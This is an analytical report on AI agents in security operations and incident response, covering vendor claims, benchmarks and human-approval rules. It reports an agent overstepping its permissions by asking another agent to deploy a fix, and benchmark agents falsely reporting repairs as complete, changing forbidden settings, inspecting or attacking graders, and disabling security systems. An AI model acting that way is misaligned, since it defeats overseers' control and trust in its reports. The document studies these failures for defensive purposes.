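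Google Cloud says automated "hunts", or searches for signs of an attack, generate roughly 97% of its security team's events. Software then presents those events to a person to judge, with a risk score and advice on where to look. The 97% therefore describes only how Google finds possible attacks.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that the company's SOC agents triage tens of thousands of unstructured threat reports a month and have cut threat mitigation time by more than 90%, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Google Cloud attributes the time saving to filtering out noise and extracting information instantly, which suggests that the agents save reading time and that containment may work much as before. Written threat reports are different from alerts, so the monthly count can't be compared with the log figures. It isn't entirely clear whether the 90% covers only Google's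 own defence or its customers' too, and none of these figures measures how often the agents make mistakes.

### Anthropic's first look at every alert

In May 2026, Anthropic described its security team's agent, CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence"), which examines every alert before an analyst sees it. For the 3:12 sign-in, CLUE could search the company's chat for the engineer's travel plans and compare the sign-in with her normal behaviour. It labels each alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score.

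Before CLUE, roughly one in three alerts was a false positive, and Anthropic says the rate is now 7%. The new rate presumably covers only alerts that still reach analysts. The other 93% aren't all attacks, because a rule can correctly detect an unusual sign-in that turns out to be permitted.

The drop to 7% is good evidence that analysts waste less time, but it doesn't show whether CLUE misses attacks. Suppose 300 alerts used to arrive, 100 of them false positives. If CLUE removes 85 false positives and no genuine alerts, 15 of the remaining 215 are false, or 7%. If it removes 88 false positives and 40 genuine alerts, 12 of the remaining 172 are false, also 7%. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches things analysts would miss, and vice versa.

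Over 30 days, CLUE made about 27,000 tool calls, including searches of logs and documents. At its average of 25 calls per session, that is roughly 1,100 investigations. Anthropic estimates that people would have needed 1,870 hours for the same work, about the time of 12 full-time analysts. But it says an analyst couldn't reasonably run that many queries in an investigation. Without CLUE, analysts would have stopped sooner or not looked at all, so most of the 1,870 hours represent extra investigation rather than labour saved.

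Anthropic lets CLUE choose how to investigate each alert, so it may treat the same alert differently on different days. A second attempt sometimes finds something the first missed, and the team is experimenting with running several investigations in parallel.

It's unclear whether analysts still look at every alert that CLUE labels a false positive. Anthropic doesn't describe CLUE locking accounts or disconnecting machines, so its role seems to end with the investigation.

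Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI may use agents just as heavily in their own security teams, but the security products that Microsoft and Amazon sell aren't evidence of how their own analysts work.

### Who approves a patch

Security teams also try to find flaws in their own code before attackers do. At Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of the merged code, several agents review each proposed change. Clinton explains in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that each agent looks for a narrow class of problem so that they don't all miss the same flaws.

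Anthropic requires approval before merging any code change, including a security patch. In some codebases, a person must approve every change. For less risky code, an agent can give the approval, and people later review a sample of changes that favours the riskier ones.

Sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. If people reviewed a random 5% of automated approvals, one bad patch would have a 95% chance of escaping review. But if an agent made the same mistake in 50 patches, reviewers would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them. The 5% is an illustration, since Clinton doesn't give the real rate.

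New code-review agents start in "shadow mode", in which a person has to approve their comments. Security staff also test them by trying to slip malicious changes past them, as in the earlier staged-attack example. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This estimate may be too high, because the agents have information about those incidents that nobody had at the time.

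Claude also influences which projects get a person's attention. Teams used to send each new design to the security staff. Now a team can approve its own project if Claude rates the risk as low enough.

The riskiest step is putting a fix into production. One of Anthropic's agents investigates production alerts and sometimes writes the code for a fix. It is allowed to write documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but it can't deploy anything. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code over Slack, on its own initiative, and asked it to push the fix.

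A human review step stopped the attempt. Nothing broke, and the fix may well have been correct, but the episode shows that restricting one agent's permissions isn't enough if it can ask another agent with more. Clinton concludes that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents. Anthropic now sends a record of every agent action to its security logging system and raises alerts when agents misbehave, much as it would for a disloyal employee. Some of the alerts that CLUE triages may be about other copies of Claude.

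Google also uses agents on its own code, including one called CodeMender. A summary generated by Google's AI and attached to *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) says the company's tools fix security bugs "much faster than before". This claim about speed doesn't show who approves the patches.

### Claims about products

Vendors' figures for security products are larger, but they describe customers' alerts, often in many organisations. Google says its Triage and Investigation agent processed more than 5 million alerts in the year to April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and cuts the review of an alert from 30 minutes to 60 seconds (TechInformed). At 29 minutes saved per alert, the total saving would be about 2.4 million hours. That figure would be far too high if analysts had no time to look at many of those alerts, as at Anthropic before CLUE.

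Anthropic's promotional article *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* reports that eSentire's Claude-based security agent matched the company's best analysts in 95% of 1,000 investigations, which leaves 50 disagreements. If only 30 of the 1,000 cases were serious attacks, the agent could have got all 30 wrong and still scored 95%. It probably did much better on serious attacks, but the overall agreement rate doesn't show that.

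Microsoft sells some of the more autonomous containment tools. *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era*, from its 2025 Ignite conference, describes "predictive shielding", which forecasts where an intruder will go next and tightens the defences there. Microsoft presents this feature as an extension of its existing automated attack disruption and lists it separately from its language-model agents, which it says work "side by side" with security teams on tasks such as sorting incidents.

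### Hugging Face's weekend in July

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is a rare publicly documented case of defenders using language models against a live attack. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, and the incident contributed to that summer's training pauses. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry into Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday 11 July and the end of their access to 13 July, about two and a half days later.

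According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security data to separate real signals from everyday noise, and a combination of those signals first revealed the intrusion. The company doesn't say when this happened, but it later improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes "any day of the week". This suggests that the warning took too long to reach a person over the weekend, in which case faster paging would have helped more than better triage.

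Hugging Face then ran agents over a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, since at 30 seconds per event, 17,000 events would take one person about 142 hours, or six people about three working days. Speed matters here because the team has to know which credentials the attackers copied before it can be sure it has replaced them all.

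Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models from other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

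Hugging Face does not attribute any of its containment and recovery work to agents. The company closed the route the attackers had used, removed them from the affected clusters, rebuilt compromised machines and replaced credentials. It thanks staff who "responded around the clock", so people probably directed most of this work and did at least some of it by hand. The company also brought in outside investigators, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. These decisions have legal and commercial consequences, and there is no sign that the company delegated them to agents.

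Hugging Face says AI let it match the attackers' speed. That seems true of the log analysis but not of the whole response, since the attackers had access for more than two days.

### What other security teams allow

Most security teams now use AI, though often informally. Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security operations for *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* and found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% have made the tools part of a defined workflow, while 43% use them without an agreed process for checking the results. The share using vendors' tools without customising them was 38%, compared with 42% a year earlier (SANS, 2025).

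Crowley also found that the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC metric for ten years. An agent that closes alerts quickly will do well on that metric even if it closes the wrong ones.

Bromiley's respondents were asked where they were confident in AI's security decisions without human involvement:

| Decision | Share confident |
| --- | --- |
| Classifying threats | 49% |
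| Ranking software flaws by urgency | 40% |
| Responding to incidents | 37% |
| Sorting alerts | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Spotting unusual behaviour | 29% |

Oddly, more people trust AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that there is one. Perhaps they imagined a response that starts after a person has confirmed the threat. Sixty-three percent reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025, and about two thirds said an AI tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Bromiley works for a company that sells AI security tools, so he has little reason to exaggerate these problems.

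Security teams that are confident in AI don't necessarily let it act alone. In a survey by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security software, only 14% of security professionals let AI take remediation actions on its own. Darktrace's *Chapter 3* also reports that 74% are limiting AI's autonomy until its outputs become easier to explain, although 89% say they already have good visibility into its reasoning. Teams might reasonably hesitate because they don't know how often the tool is wrong, rather than because its outputs are hard to explain.

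### Locking accounts and isolating machines

The 14% figure doesn't separate different kinds of action, and some containment has long been automated. Many sign-in systems, for example, use a fixed rule to lock an account after several wrong passwords.

An agent could help judge when a lockout rule is wrong. During the faulty password release, the rule would lock out thousands of legitimate customers after a few failed logins. An agent that had information about the release could recommend suspending the rule. It would also need to check whether an attacker was guessing passwords at the same time, since suspending the rule would make that easier.

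If the engineer's account is locked by mistake, she only loses access until somebody confirms her identity. If the first agent in the accuracy example locked an account for each of the 248 alerts it passed on, it would contain 49 attacks immediately and lock out up to 199 innocent people a month. A company might accept that for staff accounts, but it would be much more dangerous for accounts that programs use, because locking one of those can stop a service for everyone.

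How much disruption isolating a machine causes depends on what the machine does. Security software can already disconnect an engineer's laptop when its activity matches a fixed rule, and the engineer would lose some working time. Cluster software can replace an ordinary server within minutes, as it does when hardware fails. But disconnecting the only database that holds the password records would cause a complete outage, perhaps a worse one than the intruder intended.

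Isolation also does not stop an intruder who has copied credentials and can use them from another machine. The team then has to revoke the credentials, which can break every program that relies on them. Google's design for containment, which it was previewing for customers in April 2026, reflects these risks. TechInformed reports that agents gather the evidence and reason about the alert, while fixed playbooks control the high-impact actions.

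## Independent tests of operations agents

The companies rarely publish how often their agents are wrong. Researchers can measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests on systems where the researchers introduced every fault and so know its cause. They have mostly tested general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, not Google's AI Operator, Azure SRE Agent or AWS DevOps Agent, so the results apply only indirectly to the operators' own agents.

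### A broken copy of a working system

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, describe a benchmark with 90 problems. A test runs like this:

1. Software installs an application, such as a small social network, on a Kubernetes cluster, and simulated users start sending requests.
2. A program injects a fault. For example, it gives the service that looks up users the wrong network port.
3. The agent investigates. It can read metrics, logs and traces (records of a request's path between services) and run Kubernetes commands.
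4. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause, using nine yes-or-no questions.
5. The agent attempts a repair. Conventional software then checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

The agent has 30 minutes. Clark and colleagues ran each agent on every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with distractions, such as unrelated programs briefly restarting. Stratus, in the table below, is a research agent built for operations work.

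| Agent and model | Distractions | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |

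These models date from early 2026 or before, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

Diagnosing a fault and repairing it are partly separate skills. In the quiet system, Claude Code repaired 84% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 54% of those it hadn't. It repaired some of the latter by matching a symptom to a standard fix, and others by trying again when the problem persisted. A benchmark that tests only diagnosis therefore can't show whether an agent is ready to make changes. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends giving agents more authority only after tests at that level show that systems recover with acceptable side effects.

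The agents did worst on the 13 problems with types of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. In one, a disk intermittently failed to return data. In three runs each, Stratus and Claude Code always blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. On these 13 problems, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28% of runs without distractions and 49% with them. It's hard to see why distractions would help, and 13 problems is a small sample.

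### The 2025 baselines

Three earlier benchmarks are the usual starting point for measuring progress:

- **ITBench**, from IBM and university researchers, had 102 scenarios at publication. *ITBench* (2025) reports that agents resolved 11.4% of the SRE scenarios, 25.2% of those in security and compliance, and 25.8% of those in managing costs.
- **AIOpsLab**, from Microsoft Research, injects faults into small cloud applications. *RIVA* (2026) lists its four types of task as detecting an incident, locating it, diagnosing the cause and mitigating it. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, count 48 tasks.
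- **OpenRCA** tests diagnosis only. Its 335 failure cases come with 68 GB of recorded logs, metrics and traces. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) gives the best early result as about 11%.

These scores are out of date. Clark and colleagues included 34 problems from ITBench and AIOpsLab in their own benchmark, and Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83% of them in the quiet system. But some of the old problems can be passed without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues note that a loop that simply restarts programs can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems because restarting clears the alert, so a short script with no language model would score 44%.

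OpenRCA has remained more difficult for AI models. According to *DataTrace* (November 2026), even strong models still solve well under half of OpenRCA's cases. The successor benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks the reasoning behind answers, and a large share of the correct answers lack supporting evidence.

ITBench's successor, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), launched in May with 59 diagnosis tasks based on recorded incidents, each run three times. An agent scores zero if it misses any of the causes, and loses points for naming extra ones. For example, it gets half a point if it names the only true cause along with a program that wasn't at fault. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%. A later, undated leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, has GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra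 ranks outside the top three and took the fewest steps per task, so perhaps it stopped investigating too soon.

### Incident-Arena: 3,000 attempted repairs

The most demanding recent test of repairs is the October 2026 study by Fu and colleagues. It has 20 tasks on three applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. The faults include wrong database permissions, a badly configured queue and too few database connections. Twelve tasks combine more than one fault.

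The agents get an hour. They can read metrics and logs but can make changes only through narrow interfaces, which differ by task. When an agent reports that it has finished, simulated users keep sending requests for three more minutes while software measures errors and delays. The software also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent didn't damage data or change anything outside the task's limits. The agent has to pass all the checks.

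Fu and colleagues ran each of ten models three times at every available level of reasoning effort. The last column of this table shows an estimate of how often a model would pass the same task three times in a row.

| Model | Passed | Three in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% |
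| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 9.0% |

If every task were equally hard for Astra, it would pass a task three times in a row about 21% of the time (0.59³). It does better because it nearly always passes some tasks and never passes others. An operator could use such an agent on the faults it reliably fixes, but would first have to find out which those are.

The exact scores are uncertain. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error puts Astra's score anywhere from 43% to 74%. The paper also gives its best single result as 60%, 64.3% and 65% in different places, and two of its tables contradict each other on individual tasks.

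### Knowing when to stop

The agents often failed even after finding the fix. They typically took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they carried out every action in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. A queue might still be draining, or duplicate records left by the fault might still be causing errors. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by undoing its own work. In 38 runs, for example, it set the number of database connections correctly and later raised it above the permitted limit.

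Partial repairs were also common. In 595 runs the agent did only part of the reference fix, and in 549 of those it still declared the job complete. Among the eight models with five effort settings, more thinking raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 310 ITBench runs with three older models. The best predictor of failure was poor checking, in which the agent claimed success without good evidence.

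In a small experiment, Fu and colleagues changed one task so that a hidden program reintroduced the database fault about once a second, making a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after testing the database during the brief moment when it worked. Waiting longer, as Google's AI Operator does before it accepts that an alert has cleared, would probably have prevented these errors.

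### Harmful actions

In 448 of Fu and colleagues' failed runs, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to change. Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 affected protected database settings. The agents got minimal instructions and couldn't see the checks, so a human engineer might have made some of the same changes. Fu and colleagues don't report any human attempts at the tasks.

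In DBA-Bench, a database benchmark, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The gap may be smaller with newer models.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator access to groups of machines, typically for 30 minutes, on 12 tasks such as recovering a failed database node. Each of 18 combinations of agent and model attempted every task three times. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one of them, agents nearly always left the incident marked as open, which wouldn't affect users.

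A review of 16,511 commands flagged 27 as dangerous or improper. Most were attempts to look at the grading software, and one agent twice downloaded the published solution. Five were operational hazards, or about one per hundred of the 515 recorded runs. In these, agents deleted live copies of data, wiped a machine to make it rejoin its group, and switched off a security system across seven machines to get past one faulty rule. An operator with thousands of incidents a month couldn't accept that rate without a separate check on each action. The true rate could be higher because the review didn't cover every command.

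Investigation can do damage too. Of the 18 combinations, 13 risked destroying evidence in at least one of their attempts to diagnose a broken database. Opening the database could make its software discard a log that the agent needed to recover the data. An engineer would copy the log first. Most investigation is safe, but commands have to be classed as "read-only" by their effects rather than by the agent's intent.

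In an earlier version of Fu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 attacked the test itself by finding a way to run its own code on the machine that graded it. The researchers blamed a badly built test environment and fixed it.

### Terraform that parses but builds the wrong thing

Suppose an agent has to write a firewall rule that lets the password service reach its database, but by mistake it opens the database to the whole internet. The configuration file parses, Terraform applies it, and sign-ins work, so only a check on who else can connect would reveal the error.

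Benchmarks of infrastructure code have found many mistakes of this general kind. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) summarises two of them. On IaC-Eval, a set of hundreds of Terraform requests written by people, models did much worse than on ordinary programming tests. Many of their files were valid but didn't build what the request described. In the later IaCGen, researchers showed the model its deployment errors and let it try again. More files then deployed, but the number that matched the user's intent or met security requirements was far lower.

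The tests themselves contain errors. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that only 59% of IaC-Eval's reference solutions passed Terraform's planning step. Cloud services change often, so some of the solutions may be out of date. Low scores on this benchmark are therefore only rough evidence of what models can do.

*SWE-InfraBench* (2026) comes closer to real work because the model has to edit an existing codebase written for AWS. Unit tests then check that the code defines the right resources, permissions and connections. Because these tests examine code rather than a live system with data in it, the one-word edit from the Amazon section, which encrypts a database by deleting it and creating an empty one, might well pass. Security is also less well tested than validity. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (August 2026) still described it as an open question whether models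 that write valid Terraform also write secure Terraform.

### Test scores and company claims

The companies' diagnosis figures are much higher than the benchmark scores. AWS reported 94% accuracy for its agent during the preview, and Audible reported 84% in production, while the best score on ITBench-AA is about 56%. Differences in scoring explain some of the gap, since an engineer might count a diagnosis as right even if it named an extra suspected cause.

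The mix of incidents probably matters more. Benchmark designers pick hard and varied faults, whereas a company gets many familiar ones. If 80% of a company's incidents are familiar and its agent diagnoses 92% of those and half of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 84%. The same agent would score 50% on a benchmark of only unfamiliar faults. The benchmark score would be a better guide to how the agent will do in an unusual outage.

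Claims about resolved incidents deserve more suspicion. In Fu and colleagues' study, the agents ran out of time in 325 of 3,000 runs and declared themselves finished in the rest. Counting all the finished runs as resolved would give a success rate of 89%, but the checks confirmed only 38%. In announcing that agents resolved "up to 50%" of incidents, Microsoft didn't explain what check, if any, those repairs had to pass.

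### What the tests leave out and what they withhold

Test systems are easier to work on than production systems. The largest application in Fu and colleagues' study runs as 35 small units called pods, and the researchers know all of its connections. A large operator has thousands of services, and its engineers may first learn of a dependency between two of them during an outage. Test systems also tend to have complete logs and metrics, whereas Azure customers, for example, have to turn on some of the records that Microsoft's agent needs.

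The agent works on the test system alone, so its repair can't clash with a colleague's release. Benchmarks now include simultaneous faults more often than they used to. Agents passed 31% of Fu and colleagues' multi-fault tasks and 48% of the single-fault ones, though the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways. Most benchmarks don't put the agent under time pressure, so a repair that takes 50 minutes passes just like one that takes five, although customers would have been locked out ten times as long. Few benchmarks include false alarms, where the right response is to change nothing.

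In other ways the tests are harder than production, because the agents have no record of the company's past incidents, no colleagues to ask and no troubleshooting notes, such as the one that could have kept Claude from misdiagnosing Anthropic's broken cache. Google's nightly tests on its own past incidents partly avoid this problem. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and an operations agent, also replays real incidents with the data available at the time. Neither company's test set is public.

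It's unclear how much a company's own tools would raise the scores. Stratus, which has specialised tools, diagnosed faults in less than half the time Claude Code took with the same model, but it was right less often. Datadog says in another account of its agent that an early version got worse as it collected more records, because it had to summarise them all at once.

### Different model generations on the same tasks

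Researchers can now measure improvement between models on an unchanged set of tasks, but only over a period of months. Gao and colleagues and Fu and colleagues each ran several generations of models through the same tests:

| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfraBench, perfect attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 36% | Claude Sonnet 5: 64% |
| InfraBench, perfect attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 64% | Claude Opus 5: 72% |
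| InfraBench, perfect attempts | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 64% | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 67% |
| Incident-Arena, runs passed | Claude Opus 5: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 54% |
| Incident-Arena, runs passed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 37% | GPT-6 Sol: 39% |

The newer model scored higher in every pair, by 2 to 28 percentage points. The smaller gains could be due to chance, since each InfraBench score comes from only 36 attempts. GPT-6 Sol also cost about a third as much per run as GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes its gain more impressive.

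The gain from 47% to 56% on ITBench-AA since May is more meaningful than the difference between 11% on ITBench and 56% on ITBench-AA, provided that Artificial Analysis hasn't changed the tasks. The 11% is the share of scenarios that agents resolved, while the 56% is a diagnosis score on different tasks. There is no equally good comparison going back to 2025. OpenRCA's 335 cases could provide a longer series, but they are public, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

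## Which functions still require a person, and how fast the list is shrinking

A function requires a person if the work stops when no person acts. Suppose the faulty password release from the first section goes live at 3 am, while the team is asleep. If the agent rolls it back, the rollback doesn't require a person, even if an engineer reads about it later. If the agent finds the cause but waits for approval, customers stay locked out until someone wakes up and approves the rollback.

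People can have four different roles in that rollback:

| Role | What the engineer does | What happens if she does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing | Carries out the rollback | Sign-ins keep failing |
| Approving | Accepts the agent's plan before it starts | Sign-ins keep failing |
| Being notified | Gets a message as the agent acts, and can stop it | The agent rolls back the release |
| Reviewing later | Reads the agent's record the next day | The agent rolls back the release |

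Only doing and approving meet the test, but companies use "human in the loop" for all four. An approval request that is granted automatically after ten minutes without an answer is in effect a notification.

The test measures whether the work depends on a person, not whether that person is useful. An engineer who approves every request without reading it meets the test but adds nothing. A reviewer who finds that an agent has made the same mistake 50 times is very useful but fails the test, because the work would have continued without her. Reviewing also requires a complete record. Perforce (2026), which sells software development tools, surveyed 820 technology professionals and found that only 39% had fully automated audit trails.

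Clusters and agents can run for a while without some of the human work they depend on. If technicians stopped replacing broken servers, a training cluster would keep running until it ran out of spares. If engineers stopped updating an agent's instructions, the agent would keep working but get gradually worse as the systems around it changed.

### The highest autonomy documented so far

The table below applies the test to the cases in the earlier sections. Each row needs only one company's account, so the table shows what at least one company has done, which may not be usual.

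| Function | Highest documented autonomy | Where and when | Stops without a person? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gather evidence about an alert | Agent works alone | Google, May 2026 | No | Strong, since several companies describe it |
| Diagnose a familiar fault | Agent works alone | Amazon Ads, April–May 2026 | No | Strong on use, weak on accuracy |
| Apply a standard fix to a minor incident | Agent acts without approval | Google, May 2026 | No | Moderate, with no count of fixes |
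| Carry out a critical operation | Agent acts after approval | Google, May 2026 | Yes | Moderate |
| Widen or reverse a release | Agent acts without approval | Anthropic, undated | No | Weak, from one engineer's account |
| Change infrastructure files | Agent writes the change and a person merges it | Amazon, 2026 | Yes | Moderate, with no count of changes |
| Approve a low-risk code change | Agent approves and people check a sample | Anthropic, 2026 | No | Moderate |
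| Restart a failed training job | Fixed rules work alone | Meta, 2024; ByteDance, 2025 | Rarely | Strong, but not evidence about agents |
| Grant access to data | Agent grants a small preview | Meta, 2025 | Yes, beyond the preview | Weak on how widely Meta uses it |
| Enforce a new sign-in policy | Agent drafts it and an administrator switches it on | Microsoft, June 2026 | Yes | Strong, from product documentation |
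| Sort security alerts | Agent examines every alert first | Anthropic, May 2026 | Unclear | Moderate |
| Contain an attack | Fixed rules lock accounts and isolate laptops | Common practice | Yes, beyond those rules | Weak on what agents do |
| Replace a broken part | Person, with robots on trial | Meta, 2026 | Yes, once spares run out | Moderate |
| Sign with a root key | People | Certificate authorities | Yes | Strong |

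The functions that agents perform without waiting for a person are mostly ones where a mistake changes nothing in production or is easy to reverse. Approving low-risk code is a more surprising example, because many companies would consider human approval a basic requirement there.

### Approvals that companies expect to drop

Unfamiliar incidents still require a person, mainly because agents aren't reliable enough. Even the best model in the Incident-Arena study passed only 59% of its attempts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues accordingly have people handle novel situations that need several steps, even at L3.

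High-risk changes often require a person because the operator doesn't allow the agent to make them alone, even though it may be able to do the work, such as moving traffic off a cluster. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a system might be at L2, where it waits for approval, either because a safety check has failed or as a short-lived stage while people build trust in the safeguards. The trust-building approvals should disappear as the agent builds up a record, but failed safety checks will keep requiring approval for as long as production sometimes gets into a risky state.

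Google also has a category of "human-only actions". It gives agents their own identities, separate from employees' accounts, so that its systems can block agents from taking those actions. The white paper doesn't list them, though the list would be the most direct evidence of what Google intends to keep for people.

Other companies' rules are mixed. In PagerDuty's *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (2026), a survey of 1,000 business leaders, IT leaders and developers, 44% said they require human involvement when AI repairs customer-facing systems. Almost as many require it for coordinating a response across teams (43%) and for telling customers and colleagues about an incident (42%). Many of the 56% who didn't report a requirement for repairs may not use agents for repairs at all, since only 59% of the organisations were actively using AI in operations. The survey therefore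 doesn't show how many let agents repair such systems alone. "Involvement" could also mean any of the four roles.

Dynatrace, which like PagerDuty sells operations software, surveyed 919 senior leaders at large enterprises and reports that people verify 69% of the decisions made by AI agents. The 69% is presumably an estimate, because few companies could count every decision their agents make. It also combines checks before an action with checks afterwards, and only a check beforehand can delay the work. Just 13% of respondents relied exclusively on fully autonomous agents.

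An agent can be both unreliable at a task, such as deleting a live database, and forbidden to do it. A better model would fix the unreliability, but AWS's agent would still refuse because AWS built that refusal into the product.

### What the standards demand

Companies often say that auditors require a person to approve changes. This is true of some standards but not others. The relevant documents for a large operator include:

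- PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, which applies to systems that handle card data
- NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls
- ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security
- SOC 2, a type of audit report that cloud companies give their customers
- The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements, which cover organisations that issue website certificates, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft

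Their wording differs a lot, even within one document:

| Document | Task | Who has to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Approve access privileges | "Authorized personnel", so a human |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Be available at any hour for suspected security incidents | Designated personnel, so a human |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Approve a production change | "Authorized parties" |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Review security logs | Automated tools |
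| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5 | Give dual authorization | Two individuals, if the organisation adopts this control |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Manage changes | Whoever the organisation's own procedure names |
| SOC 2 criteria | Authorise, test and approve changes | "The entity", meaning the company |
| Baseline Requirements | Sign a certificate with a root key | An authorised individual |

PCI DSS requires personnel to approve access to card systems and defines personnel as employees, contractors and similar workers, so an agent can't give that approval. Changes need approval from "authorized parties", a term that could more easily include software, although the accompanying guidance was clearly written with people in mind. Log reviews may not rely on people alone under the standard, because there are too many logs for people to read.

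NIST's dual authorization control clearly means two humans, but it isn't in any of NIST's standard baselines, the sets of controls that agencies start from, so an organisation has to choose to add it. ISO 27001 requires companies to separate conflicting duties so that nobody can both make a change and approve it, but it doesn't specify that both parties must be human. A company could argue that a separate agent satisfies the rule, and an auditor could reply that two copies of the same model aren't separate.

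A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company follows the controls it described, and these often matter more than the criteria. If the company wrote that an engineer approves every change, it needs an engineer to approve changes until it rewrites that description. A customer contract can impose the same requirement and may be harder to change.

The Baseline Requirements contain the clearest demand for a person. An authorised individual has to "deliberately issue a direct command" before a root key signs anything, although software routinely issues ordinary website certificates under the same document. The rule evidently exists because one mistake with a root key could undermine trust in every certificate below it.

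### Key ceremonies

The people responsible for a root key, which sits at the top of a chain of trust, use it in a formal key ceremony. The best documented ceremonies protect the Domain Name System, which translates names such as google.com into network addresses. ICANN, which coordinates the system, holds them about four times a year at one of two guarded sites, in California and Virginia.

1. ICANN's staff meet outside volunteers who hold the keys to locked boxes. Each site has seven such volunteers, and at least three have to attend.
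2. They open the safes and take out smartcards and a device that contains the root key. The device works only with enough of the cards.
3. The device signs the working keys that the system will use for roughly the next three months.
4. They lock everything away again. ICANN publishes the script and a recording.

This work still requires people. If nobody held another ceremony, the signatures would expire months later, and computers that check them would reject the answers they got.

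ICANN has already reduced how often it needs people for its key-signing ceremonies. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, a small group signed enough keys for nine months so that ICANN could skip later ceremonies if travel remained impossible. But some people still had to attend. The ceremony exists so that no single person, company or program can use the key. Three agents built on one model would be poor substitutes for three volunteers from different countries, since an attacker who found a way to deceive one agent could probably deceive them all.

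Companies can use HashiCorp's software to store the passwords that programs in their clusters need. By default, it splits its unlocking key into five shares and needs any three of them after a restart. If each of the five holders independently has a 50% chance of answering the phone at 3 am, the chance of reaching at least three is also 50%. Many companies would find that unacceptable, so HashiCorp lets them unlock the software automatically through a cloud provider's key service. This removes the need for people to unlock it, without using a language model, but it also makes the cloud service a single target for attackers.

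### Break-glass access

Break-glass access allows action before review, because waiting for approval would prolong an emergency. No large operator appears to have published a case of an agent using it.

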